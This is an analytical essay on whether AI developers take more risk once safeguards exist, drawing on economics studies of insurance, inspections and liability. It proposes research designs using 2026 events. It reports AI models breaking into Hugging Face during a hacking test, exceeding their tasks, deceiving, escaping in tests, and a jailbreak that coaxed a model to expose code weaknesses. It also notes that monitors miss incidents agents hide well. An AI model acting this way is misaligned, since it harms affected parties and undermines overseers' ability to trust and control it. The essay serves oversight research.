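In factories, the laws seem to have had the opposite effect. Chelius studied 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that deaths from machinery fell. When Buffum reanalysed the data, some versions of the analysis gave a smaller fall that could have been due to chance. Fishback and Kantor suggest that factory owners could prevent accidents more cheaply than mine owners could. Factory owners could put guards on blades, and a foreman could probably speak to sixty men in two hours. In a mine, speaking to that many men took all day, and the roof might become unsafe as soon as the foreman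 left. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to prevent them.

If the same is true of AI developers, compensation will be strongest where managers can't easily see it. A chief executive knows when the company releases a model, but not whether an engineer reads each action an AI agent proposes before approving it.

Fishback and Kantor argue that the laws did not leave miners worse off, because the miners chose to trade some safety for higher pay. That argument doesn't apply to AI, because many of the people a dangerous model could hurt would get no share of the developer's earnings.

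### Why more claims may not mean more injuries

Researchers prefer to count deaths because deaths are hard to hide or invent. When workers' compensation began, reports of non-fatal accidents rose enormously, while reports of deaths rose much less. Even so, Fishback and Kantor can't rule out that better reporting explains some of the increase in coal-mining deaths.

Studies of more recent decades have mostly compared benefits of different sizes. In *Incentive Effects of Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Krueger (1989) found that when benefits were 10% higher, 6.7% more workers received them, though there was no significant effect among women. Krueger's widely cited 1990 estimate was slightly higher, at 7.4%.

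Higher benefits can increase claims by leading workers to take less care, invent injuries, or claim for real injuries they would otherwise not have reported. Suppose 50 workers in a factory get hurt each year and 30 of them claim. If higher benefits lead 36 of the 50 to claim, claims rise by 20% even though the factory is just as dangerous.

Bronchetti and McInerney (2012), in *Revisiting Incentive Effects in Workers' Compensation*, doubted that claims had risen much. Most states pay two-thirds of a worker's previous wage up to a maximum, so people with higher benefits tend to have higher earnings. People with different earnings do different jobs and claim at different rates, so earnings are a confounder. The most useful variation comes from the maximum, which differs between states. In 2003, an injured worker who had earned $900 a week would have received $600 in Illinois but only $400 in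 New York.

Using surveys from 1977 to 2004, Bronchetti and McInerney showed that the usual adjustment for earnings was too crude. When they modelled the link between earnings and claims more flexibly, they found that a 10% rise in benefits increased the number of recipients by less than 1%. Researchers studying AI developers could easily make the same mistake with capability, because safeguards depend on capability much as benefits depend on earnings. If danger rises slowly with capability at first and then steeply, a straight-line adjustment for capability could leave a false link between safeguards and risk.

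Benefits can also change how serious injuries look. Meyer, Viscusi and Durbin (1990), in *Workers' Compensation and Injury Duration*, studied a change in benefits that affected only some workers. Those who became eligible for 10% more money stayed off work about 3 to 4% longer, while the others' time off did not change. Someone who measured danger by days lost would conclude that accidents had become worse. Krueger (1990), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance and the Duration of Workplace Injuries*, found that injured employees tend to return to work sooner when their company insures itself and so bears the full cost of their absence.

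### Compulsory car insurance

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, looked for moral hazard among drivers using state data from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. Using the laws as an instrumental variable, they estimated that each percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%. They also found that no-fault laws, which limit people's right to sue the driver who caused an accident, raised deaths by about 6%.

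Cohen and Dehejia's other estimates cast doubt on the first result. If insuring one more driver in a hundred raises deaths by 2%, a law that leads 2.4 more in a hundred to get insurance should raise deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia related deaths directly to the laws, two of the three versions of their analysis showed no significant change. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. That can't fully explain the gap, because the extra care would also have lowered the 2% estimate. The two calculations may also cover different years, since the figures on uninsured drivers start only in 1976.

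*On the road again* reached a similar conclusion by studying a different kind of law. It found that American states that raised the minimum insurance cover drivers had to buy between 1982 and 2006 tended to have higher death rates.

### Safety inspections chosen by lottery

Government inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident, so inspected workplaces were more dangerous than others to begin with. Comparing the two groups therefore makes inspections look useless. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection makes inspections look too effective, because injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year anyway.

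From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the companies chosen with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected companies relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The average injury therefore cost about 18% less (0.74 ÷ 0.906 ≈ 0.82), which suggests that inspections reduced serious injuries more than minor ones. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years.

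The researchers measured injuries with workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that companies keep for the safety agency. Levine (2012) explained why in testimony to Congress about the study. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order companies to fill them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection that made the workplace safer. When the federal agency fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, very large factories' reported injury rates more than doubled. Inspections don't change a company's reasons for recording compensation claims.

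The researchers did not know which companies had been in the lottery and lost, so they had to create a comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and size. Because of this, the study was not quite a randomised experiment, and the US Department of Labor rated its evidence as "moderate" when it reviewed the study.

A later study of federal inspections did have the full list. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, it covered 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over about four years, or by 4% at the workplaces inspectors actually visited. Chance alone would produce an effect this large about 7% of the time. The true effect of most inspections may well be closer to 4% than to 9.4%.

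Each study estimated the total effect of an inspection, including how workers and managers responded to it, so neither measured risk compensation itself. Suppose the repairs that inspectors ordered in California would have prevented 12% of injuries if everyone had worked as before. The offset ratio would then be 1 − 9.4 ÷ 12, or about 0.2. If the repairs alone would have prevented 9.4%, the ratio would be 0. Nobody estimated the direct effect, so the data fit both ratios, but they make it unlikely that compensation cancels the whole benefit.

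### Companies that gained or lost protection

Some of the best evidence on companies comes from a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*. When a subsidiary goes bankrupt, its parent company may have to pay to clean up the toxic waste the subsidiary left behind. Before the ruling, courts in some parts of the country made a parent pay whenever it had enough control over the subsidiary. The Supreme Court decided that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting site. This gave parents in those regions more new protection than parents in regions where courts already used a narrow rule.

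Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study the subsidiaries of 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants in different regions that had the same parent, and plants in different regions that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the newly protected regions released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. These plants did not produce more goods, but they made 15 to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution.

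The design is strong because a court, not the companies, decided who gained protection, and because comparing plants with the same parent company removes differences in how cautious parent companies are. But plants report their own emissions, so a parent company with less to fear might have let them report more honestly. The drop in pollution control makes this less likely, but plants reported that themselves too.

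Protection does not always lead companies to endanger others. In 1997, American energy companies gained access to weather derivatives, contracts that pay out when the weather is unusually hot or cold. *Risk Management and Firm Value*, by Pérez-González and Yun, compared companies whose income had depended heavily on the weather before 1997 with companies whose income had not. The weather-dependent companies were more likely to use the contracts, and then borrowed and invested more. *In Defense of 'Weapons of Financial Mass Destruction'* (Andrews, 2013) reports that their market value rose by at least 6%. These companies took more financial risk once they had protection, but more debt does not necessarily make a power company more dangerous to its neighbours.

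Insurance can make companies more careful. Before 2001, small oil drillers in Texas had little reason to worry about large spills, because they could go bankrupt instead of paying. From 2001 the state required drillers to buy insurance for damage they could not afford, and insurers charged more to companies with bad safety records. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that small companies produced less and that their environmental records improved substantially. A chart of Boomhower's data in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers broke water protection rules less often after the change, while large drillers broke them as often as before. The small drillers with the worst records left the business.

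The Texan and *Bestfoods* results are consistent, because in both cases companies took more care when they had to pay for more of the damage. Whether insurance makes a company more or less careful therefore depends on what it would have paid without insurance, and on whether its premium rises when it takes risks.

### Audits of AI developers at random times

A regulator could copy California's lottery by choosing AI developers' projects at random and auditing them without warning. There are too few developers to compare audited companies with unaudited ones, but each company runs many projects in which AI agents do real work. Suppose six developers had 20 such projects each, and the regulator audited a random half of each company's projects during the year. That would give 60 audited projects and 60 unaudited ones. If the number of unsafe agent actions typically varied between projects by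 about half the average, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 18% of the average. The study could reliably detect the audits' effect only if it was larger than the effect of Cal/OSHA's inspections.

This would estimate the total effect of an audit, as the Californian study did. To isolate risk compensation, the auditors could also vary when managers learn that a project has passed. They would report every serious problem immediately. If they found none, they would draw lots to decide whether to tell the managers at once or six weeks later. If managers who knew their project had passed gave their agents more freedom during those six weeks than managers who were still waiting, the reassurance must have caused the difference.

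Auditors should not judge a safety measure by the companies that volunteer for it. Levine makes this point about a federal scheme that recognises companies with good safety practices, but only if their injury rates are below average for their industry. If 100 companies with average rates adopted the scheme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those could join. The members' records would show a clear improvement. A certificate for AI developers with few incidents would mislead auditors in the same way.

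Embedded evaluators are harder to study than surprise audits. Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators and its plan for a trial waiting period on the same day. Johnson also quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company had recently held back models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Comparing Anthropic before and after that day would mix the evaluators' effect with the effects of these other changes.

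If a law required every developer to admit evaluators, legislators could stagger the start dates and choose the order at random. Six developers starting three months apart could be arranged in 720 orders, so if changes in risk-taking closely followed the chosen order, they would be hard to attribute to chance. But rivals could still respond to one another, and the last developer to start would have more than a year to prepare.

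### What liability insurance could reveal

Laws that required developers to buy insurance or capped their liability would give researchers another source of variation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes capping the liability of developers who earn a safety certificate. It cites the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get.

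A liability cap alone could have the same effect as the *Bestfoods* ruling. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and extra safety work costing $200 million would halve that chance. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would save $250 million on average (0.5% of $50 billion), so the work would be worth doing. With a cap of $10 billion, the developer would save only $50 million on average, so it would be better off skipping the work. The certificate would then have to require the work that the cap had made unprofitable.

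A researcher could compare developers just before and after they gained or lost insurance cover, as long as their own safety record did not decide the date. The terms of each policy would matter as much as the date. A flat premium gives a developer no financial reason to be careful, whereas a premium that rises after each incident does. But a rising premium also gives the developer a reason to hide incidents, so its insurance claims would be a poor measure of danger. An insurer also cannot wait for a few catastrophes to learn which developers should pay more. It would have to inspect their safeguards, and the inspections might change behaviour more than the premium does.

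### When better monitoring makes a developer look worse

An AI developer's incident log, like a factory's injury log, can show more incidents simply because the company is looking harder for them, and audits, evaluators and insurers all lead it to do so. A careful developer with good monitoring may report 40 unsafe actions by its agents in a month while a careless one reports 10. Selective disclosure in system cards makes such comparisons even less reliable, since the careless developer can choose not to publish its 10.

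Two independent searches of the same logs can be used to estimate the total number of incidents. Suppose a developer's monitor flags 30 unsafe actions in a month. An evaluator who hasn't seen that list checks the same logs and finds 20, of which 12 are also on the monitor's list. The monitor caught 60% of the evaluator's 20, so its 30 are probably about 60% of the total, or 50. If the monitor flagged 15 in a month a year earlier, and the same check showed that it caught only 25%, the total then was about 60. Incidents would then have fallen by about a sixth over the year, even though the number flagged doubled.

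Ecologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. If the monitor and the evaluator both miss the incidents that agents hide best, the estimate will be too low, and it could stay too low as agents get better at hiding them.

Another solution is to keep the old logs and run the same detector on both years' logs. The detector will miss some incidents, but it should miss a similar share each time unless the agents have changed. New models may misbehave in ways an old detector can't detect, so the researcher should also try the newest detector on the old logs.

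Some outcomes depend much less on how hard a developer looks for them. The best substitute for a coal mine death may be harm that someone outside the company records for their own reasons. For example, a hospital might find an AI agent in its network, or a customer might have to restore deleted files from a backup. Inside the company, the permissions given to each agent and the date when staff first used a model are also good choices, because computer systems record them automatically and reporting rules don't affect them.

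### Opposite responses inside one company

Workers' compensation made employers more careful and workers less careful, and Fishback could tell from the death rate only which response was larger. If the two responses had been equal, the death rate would have stayed the same even though both employers and workers had changed their behaviour.

People at an AI developer also stand to gain and lose different things. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage a model does. Managers with share options gain a lot if a risky release succeeds and lose little if it fails. Safety staff may get the blame for a disaster but little of the profit from a success. Akey and Appel found that differences like these matter. The rise in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was more volatile. It was also concentrated among subsidiaries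 less able to pay their debts and parents close to financial trouble.

Suppose a developer buys insurance against harm to its customers, and the insurer requires more product testing. Safety staff leave internal research to do the testing, and research managers don't replace them because they assume the insurance covers the whole company.

| Unsafe agent actions per month | Before insurance | After insurance |
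|---|---|---|
| In products for customers | 30 | 20 |
| In internal research | 10 | 20 |
| Whole company | 40 | 40 |

Customers are safer, but unsafe actions have doubled in the part of the company where the newest models work with the fewest restrictions. The company's total number of unsafe actions doesn't change, so a researcher who had only that number would wrongly conclude that insurance made no difference.

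To find such responses, a study should record each group's decisions separately. It could track the deadlines and agent permissions that managers set, the tests that safety staff run and the objections they raise, and the safety budget that the board approves. The same safeguard can shift these decisions in different directions. If managers shorten deadlines and safety staff object more often, the company may still release its next model on the usual date, but only because the two changes offset each other. If a few safety staff then left, the shorter deadlines could easily lead to an earlier release.

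A company can also shift risk to other companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil companies often sell their least profitable wells to smaller companies, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. The seller's record improves even though the well has become more dangerous. An AI developer could similarly have a contractor run its riskiest tests, or let a partner offer a model under looser rules. A study should therefore follow each model wherever it is used, including outside the company that trained it.

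## Using accidents and alarms that change perceived risk

If people take more risk when they feel safer, they should take less when something alarms them, so accidents and warnings can also test for risk compensation. Studying them can show how much a developer slows down when a danger looks worse, and how long the slowdown lasts. A developer that doesn't slow down probably wasn't holding back because of safety concerns, so a new safeguard is unlikely to make it less careful. These studies can't produce an offset ratio because an alarm, like insurance, has no direct effect.

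### Sweden changes sides

On Sunday 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The next day it had 125 reported traffic accidents, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to normal over the next six weeks. Traffic deaths also fell sharply and took about two years to return to their old level.

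Wilde argued that drivers overestimated the new danger and relaxed as they learned better. But Sweden also lowered its speed limits for a time with the switch, and slower traffic kills fewer people whether or not drivers are afraid. This may partly explain why deaths stayed down so much longer than claims, since speed matters more in a head-on collision than in a parking scrape.

Drivers could also see better after the switch. More than 90% of Swedes already had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gives a clearer view of oncoming traffic when overtaking on a road where people drive on the right. This advantage was permanent, but growing traffic could have hidden its effect when accidents returned to their old level. When parliament approved the switch in 1963, the number of cars was forecast to rise from 1.5 million to 2.8 million by 1975, or about 5% a year. At that rate, two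 years of growth would have brought total deaths back to their old level even if each car had become 10% safer for good. Deaths per kilometre driven would therefore measure caution better than total deaths.

Iceland's drivers switched sides of the road in May 1968, and accidents there followed a similar pattern. That makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule out explanations that apply to both countries.

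### How an event study works

An event study compares an outcome before and after a dated event. Financial economists use the method to measure how share prices react to news. The researcher uses the earlier data to estimate what would have happened without the event, then subtracts:

response to the event = actual outcome − expected outcome

Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's systems. A researcher counts how many times a week the developer runs agents with internet access. Before the break-in, that number had been growing by about 10 each week.

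| Week, counting from the incident | Expected runs | Actual runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks before | 280 | 282 | +1% |
| 1 week before | 290 | 288 | −1% |
| 1 week after | 310 | 155 | −50% |
| 4 weeks after | 340 | 255 | −25% |
| 8 weeks after | 380 | 361 | −5% |

The two weeks before the incident show whether the number of runs was already falling below the trend, which would mean something else was slowing the company down. The caution fades in the later weeks, and almost none is left after two months. Someone who simply compared the last row with the week before the incident would see a 25% increase and might conclude that the break-in had made the company bolder.

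Ideally, the event comes as a surprise. Sweden's government spent four years preparing people for the switch to driving on the right, but this did little harm to the comparison because nobody could switch early. A developer, however, can slow down weeks before it announces anything. The researcher therefore needs to know when the company's leaders learned of a danger, as well as when they told the public.

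### The alarms and delays of 2026

The table lists eight events that a study might use.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Delay to | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | General release | About two months, until a safer version | A leap in hacking ability |
| June | US government shuts down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Use of both models | At least 7 days | A way round Fable's safeguards |
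| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Different for each workload | The break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | Astra work below the new security standard | At least 11 days for many workloads | The possible capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and no end date for the largest run | The break-in, Astra and rapid progress in research |
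| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | None | Release came 27 days after the Astra warning | None |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | October release | No new date | Poor results in alignment tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay | Its next frontier model | Six weeks, possibly longer | Safeguards not ready |

Epoch AI reported in June that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software. When the safer version came out that month, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

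Soon afterwards the White House used export controls to shut down both of Anthropic's new models. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #173* that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It involved asking Fable to fix insecure code, which reveals where the weaknesses are. Older models could also easily find the weaknesses used in the demonstration. Anthropic saw no need to withdraw the model. The blogger strongly opposed the shutdown, so officials might well describe it differently. The account dates from the seventh day, so the table gives only a minimum length.

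After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI immediately stopped the affected research runs. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. The month of the break-in is easy to get wrong. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), published on 18 August, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published in September, both place it "last month". A researcher who relied on the Axios article would date the break-in to August and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had started slowing down before it happened.

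Dates can also help to identify what caused the pause. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording implies, it began no later than 4 August. But OpenAI didn't conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra until the evening of 6 August, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That conclusion therefore can't have started the pause, although early test results might have. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes a reason to suspect Astra, which is that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI staff also told a security conference that week that the company was already slowing its research, according to Axios. An event study that used 7 August as its date would find changes that began before the event.

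The pause was narrower than many headlines suggested. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that it did not cover all research, all training or products for customers. By 8 September the company had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, which had just produced a proof for one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. A researcher who coded August as "training paused" would miss the work that continued.

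Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* describes a delay, while Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes a cancellation. This affects the coding because a delayed model should be recorded as still awaiting release, while a cancelled one will never have a release date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so cancellation seems the better code.

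### Did the caution fade?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after warning about it. Judging by dates alone, the company's caution faded faster than that of Swedish drivers, whose insurance claims took six weeks to return to their previous level.

Other evidence makes this less convincing. Axios reported that three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Three weeks later, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither event would have been likely if the alarm had simply passed. But GPT-6.1's poor test results were a new reason for alarm, so shelving it shows that OpenAI still responded to bad news, not that its caution had lasted since July.

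The training that OpenAI put on hold is harder to track. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October, 66 days after describing the August hold, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems. It had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training. But the announcement may refer to the end of a different halt, because Jackson links to a Guardian report of 27 September that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models. If there were two short halts, treating them as one long one would overstate how long the company's caution lasted.

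OpenAI says better safeguards allowed the work to resume. The order of events fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that alarm faded during the two months engineers spent improving the safeguards. Both may be true. A company could finish most of the planned improvements and then, less worried than in August, decide that the rest could wait.

Caution sometimes fades for good reason. Swedish drivers were on the road every day and soon found that driving on the right was no more dangerous than driving on the left. A developer learns much less from a few months without an incident. If its agents have a 5% chance of escaping in any given month, there is a 74% chance that they won't escape in six months, so leaders who relaxed after six months without an incident would have very little evidence that the danger had gone.

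### Data that could separate better safeguards from a passing alarm

Because OpenAI decided on each workload separately, it should have much better data than its public announcements contain. A researcher would want the dates on which each workload stopped, met the new security standard and resumed. Suppose a developer stops 40 workloads and half meet the standard within four weeks. The table shows how many would have resumed by then under each explanation.

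| Workloads resumed after four weeks | Of the 20 that met the standard | Of the 20 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Resumption depends on safeguards | 18 | 1 |
| Resumption depends on alarm passing | 10 | 9 |

The researcher must use the standard that the company wrote when the work stopped, because a company that was no longer worried could lower the standard, and then every workload would appear to meet it. The researcher should also compare similar kinds of work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, so these might resume earlier for reasons unrelated to alarm.

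Monitoring alerts would provide even more data. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Each alert therefore requires a small decision about risk, and a company makes many more of these decisions than it does about releases.

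Suppose staff dismiss 60% of alerts as false in September and 85% in December. They may have become careless, or more of the alerts may really be false. Reviewers who don't know the dates could recheck a sample of dismissed alerts from each month. If 2% were real breaches in both months, there is no sign that staff became less careful. If the share rose from 2% to 8%, staff were probably dismissing alerts too easily.

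The researcher also needs evidence from new tests when a model has failed its safety tests. Fazl Barez of Oxford University made this point about GPT-6.1 in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the problem, so a higher score on those tests would be weak evidence of a better safeguard. If the next model passed them but did badly on similar tests written by outsiders, the company would have resumed work without solving the problem, whether or not its leaders knew it.

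### Incidents follow from earlier risk-taking

An event study assumes that the date of the event has nothing to do with what the developer was already doing. AI incidents often break this assumption. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, the models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. Developers that run more tests like this will have more incidents, mostly in the months when they test most.

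Suppose a developer normally runs 20 dangerous tests a month but runs 60 in July to prepare for a release. If each test has a 1% chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one is 45% in July and 18% in an ordinary month. An incident happens in July, and in August the developer goes back to 20 tests because the preparations are over. A researcher using an event study would conclude that the incident cut dangerous testing by two-thirds, although the incident had no effect. To guard against this error, the researcher could measure how quickly testing fell after earlier bursts that ended without an incident.

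A rival's incident is better to study than the developer's own, because its date doesn't depend on how much risk the developer takes. A researcher could study how Anthropic behaved after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, the same alarm led OpenAI to pause part of its training and Anthropic to carry on, perhaps because Anthropic trusted its safeguards more.

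But Anthropic had its own alarms that summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed similar escapes during internal testing. The UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. So Anthropic is a poor comparison group for OpenAI too. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling safely. If so, comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would understate the effect.

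### Alarms, safeguards and governments arrive together

OpenAI announced its new security measures and its concern about Astra in the same post on 7 August. Installing safeguards takes time even when nobody is worried, and OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. Some of the August slowdown may therefore have been due to engineering work rather than caution, and that part would have ended once the work was done.

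Workloads that already met the new standard could help distinguish between pauses made out of caution and pauses made for engineering work. These workloads needed no engineering work, so if the company paused them too, caution is the more likely reason.

Several of the events are also too close together. A 30-day window starting on 7 August includes the announcement of the pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the average for that window would mix the effects of a warning, a slowdown and a launch. A shorter window would avoid some of the overlap but would miss any fading of those effects.

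The government decided to shut down Fable, so the shutdown is not direct evidence of Anthropic's caution. A study should exclude the days it lasted from any measure of how long Anthropic chose to hold models back. The shutdown could still affect later decisions at rivals that feared the same treatment. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. The same week, the administration was briefing companies on a new process for evaluating models before release.

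By September there was also pressure not to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, Axios reported. If OpenAI's caution seemed to fade after August, the company may have been less worried about Astra, less afraid of being shut down, or more afraid of being blamed for losing the race. A record of the companies' meetings with officials would help distinguish these explanations, as would a comparison between dangers the government had acted on, such as hacking, and dangers it had mostly left to the companies.

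### Stated reasons and real reasons

A company's explanation for a delay may be true but incomplete. On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar explanation, that the safeguards were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improved. But OpenAI's post that day listed the Hugging Face break-in first among the developments that had made the work more urgent. A researcher should record all these statements and code the reason as mixed.

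GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's milder description. Such a model could be dangerous, but it would also sell badly, since few customers want an agent that misreports what it has done. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, compared it to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and a carmaker would hold back such a car even if it cared only about sales.

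How much a developer loses by delaying a release gives some indication of its motive. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it probably lost much less by shelving an update than it would have by holding back its main product. Baronchelli also pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. Without that, outsiders can't compare the risk OpenAI avoided with what it gave up.

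The company's internal use of the model would be more revealing. If its leaders think the model is dangerous because it exceeds its instructions, they should restrict their own staff's use of it too, but if they only think it would disappoint customers, they may keep using it for research. The company's internal records could also show that a delay it presented as a safety decision had technical or commercial causes. For example, if engineers reported that a model was too slow or too expensive to run before anyone raised a safety concern, safety probably wasn't the main reason for the delay.

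Anthropic's delay passes part of this test because, as Johnson reports, the company is also limiting employees' use of its new model. But Amodei also presented the delay as an example that might persuade other companies to support a larger halt. A company that wants to set an example has a reason to delay a release even when it isn't especially worried, or to announce a pause when the release was going to be late anyway.

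The six-week delay ends on 11 January 2027, and Amodei has said Anthropic could extend it if the company's progress on safety and security isn't good enough by then. If the company writes down beforehand what progress it requires and gives the document to its embedded evaluators, they can check whether the safeguards met that standard before work resumed.

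## Using legal and company cutoffs

Many safety rules impose stricter duties above a cutoff, such as a size or score, so researchers can compare cases on either side of it at the same time instead of relying on dates, as event studies do. The EU's and California's AI laws set cutoffs for the amount of computation used in training, and developers' safety frameworks set them for capabilities.

### Comparing cases on either side of a line

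A law might require a collision-warning system in every truck heavier than 12 tonnes. Regression discontinuity measures the effect of a rule like this by comparing cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. A truck of 12.1 tonnes is almost identical to one of 11.9 tonnes, except that it must have the system. Comparing all heavy trucks with all light ones could make the system look useless, because heavy trucks have more accidents anyway.

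| Weight in tonnes | Warning system | Accidents per 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 11.0–11.5 | No | 39 |
| 11.5–12.0 | No | 40 |
| 12.0–12.5 | Yes | 35 |
| 12.5–13.0 | Yes | 36 |

On each side of the line, accidents rise by 1 from one band to the next. Without the system, trucks of 12.0 to 12.5 tonnes would therefore have had about 41 accidents. They had 35, so the system prevented 6. If track tests suggest that the system would have prevented 10 if everyone had driven as before, the offset ratio is 1 − 6 ÷ 10, or 0.4.

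The comparison fails if owners can choose which side of the cutoff their trucks fall on. Some may order a truck of 11.9 tonnes to avoid paying for the system. If those owners also neglect their brakes, trucks just below the cutoff will have more accidents for reasons unrelated to the system, which will make the system look better than it is.

The standard check for such manipulation, often called the McCrary test, compares the number of cases just below and just above the cutoff. Suppose most weight bands contain about 100 trucks, but the band just below the cutoff has 150 and the band just above has 50. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so about 50 owners probably ordered lighter trucks to avoid the rule.

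The cluster of trucks just below the line suggests that a regression discontinuity comparison would be unfair, but a bunching study uses it to measure how strongly owners wanted to avoid the rule. Researchers use the bands further from the line to estimate how many trucks each band would have held without the rule, then compare that estimate with the actual number just below the line.

### The cutoffs in the two laws

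The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions). This figure is still in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026. California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. It also counts operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

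SB 53 also has a revenue test. As signed, the law applies its heaviest duties only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The leading developers earn many times that amount, so the test separates them from start-ups but not from one another.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission can designate a model below the EU's line, and that a developer above it can contest the presumption. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the difference in outcomes at the line by the difference in the share of models that have the extra duties. Suppose 10% of models just below the line have those duties, compared with 85% just above it, and outside testing lasts 3 days longer just above. The duties then added about 3 ÷ 0.75, or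 4 days. Cohen and Einav divided by the rise in belt use for the same reason.

### How many models lie near the lines

The research institute Epoch AI estimates how much computation went into well-known models. Its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 that probably reached the EU's cutoff, the newest from mid-2025.

| Estimated operations | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 to 5 × 10^25 | 10 |
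| 5 to 10 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| More than 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| No estimate | 8 |

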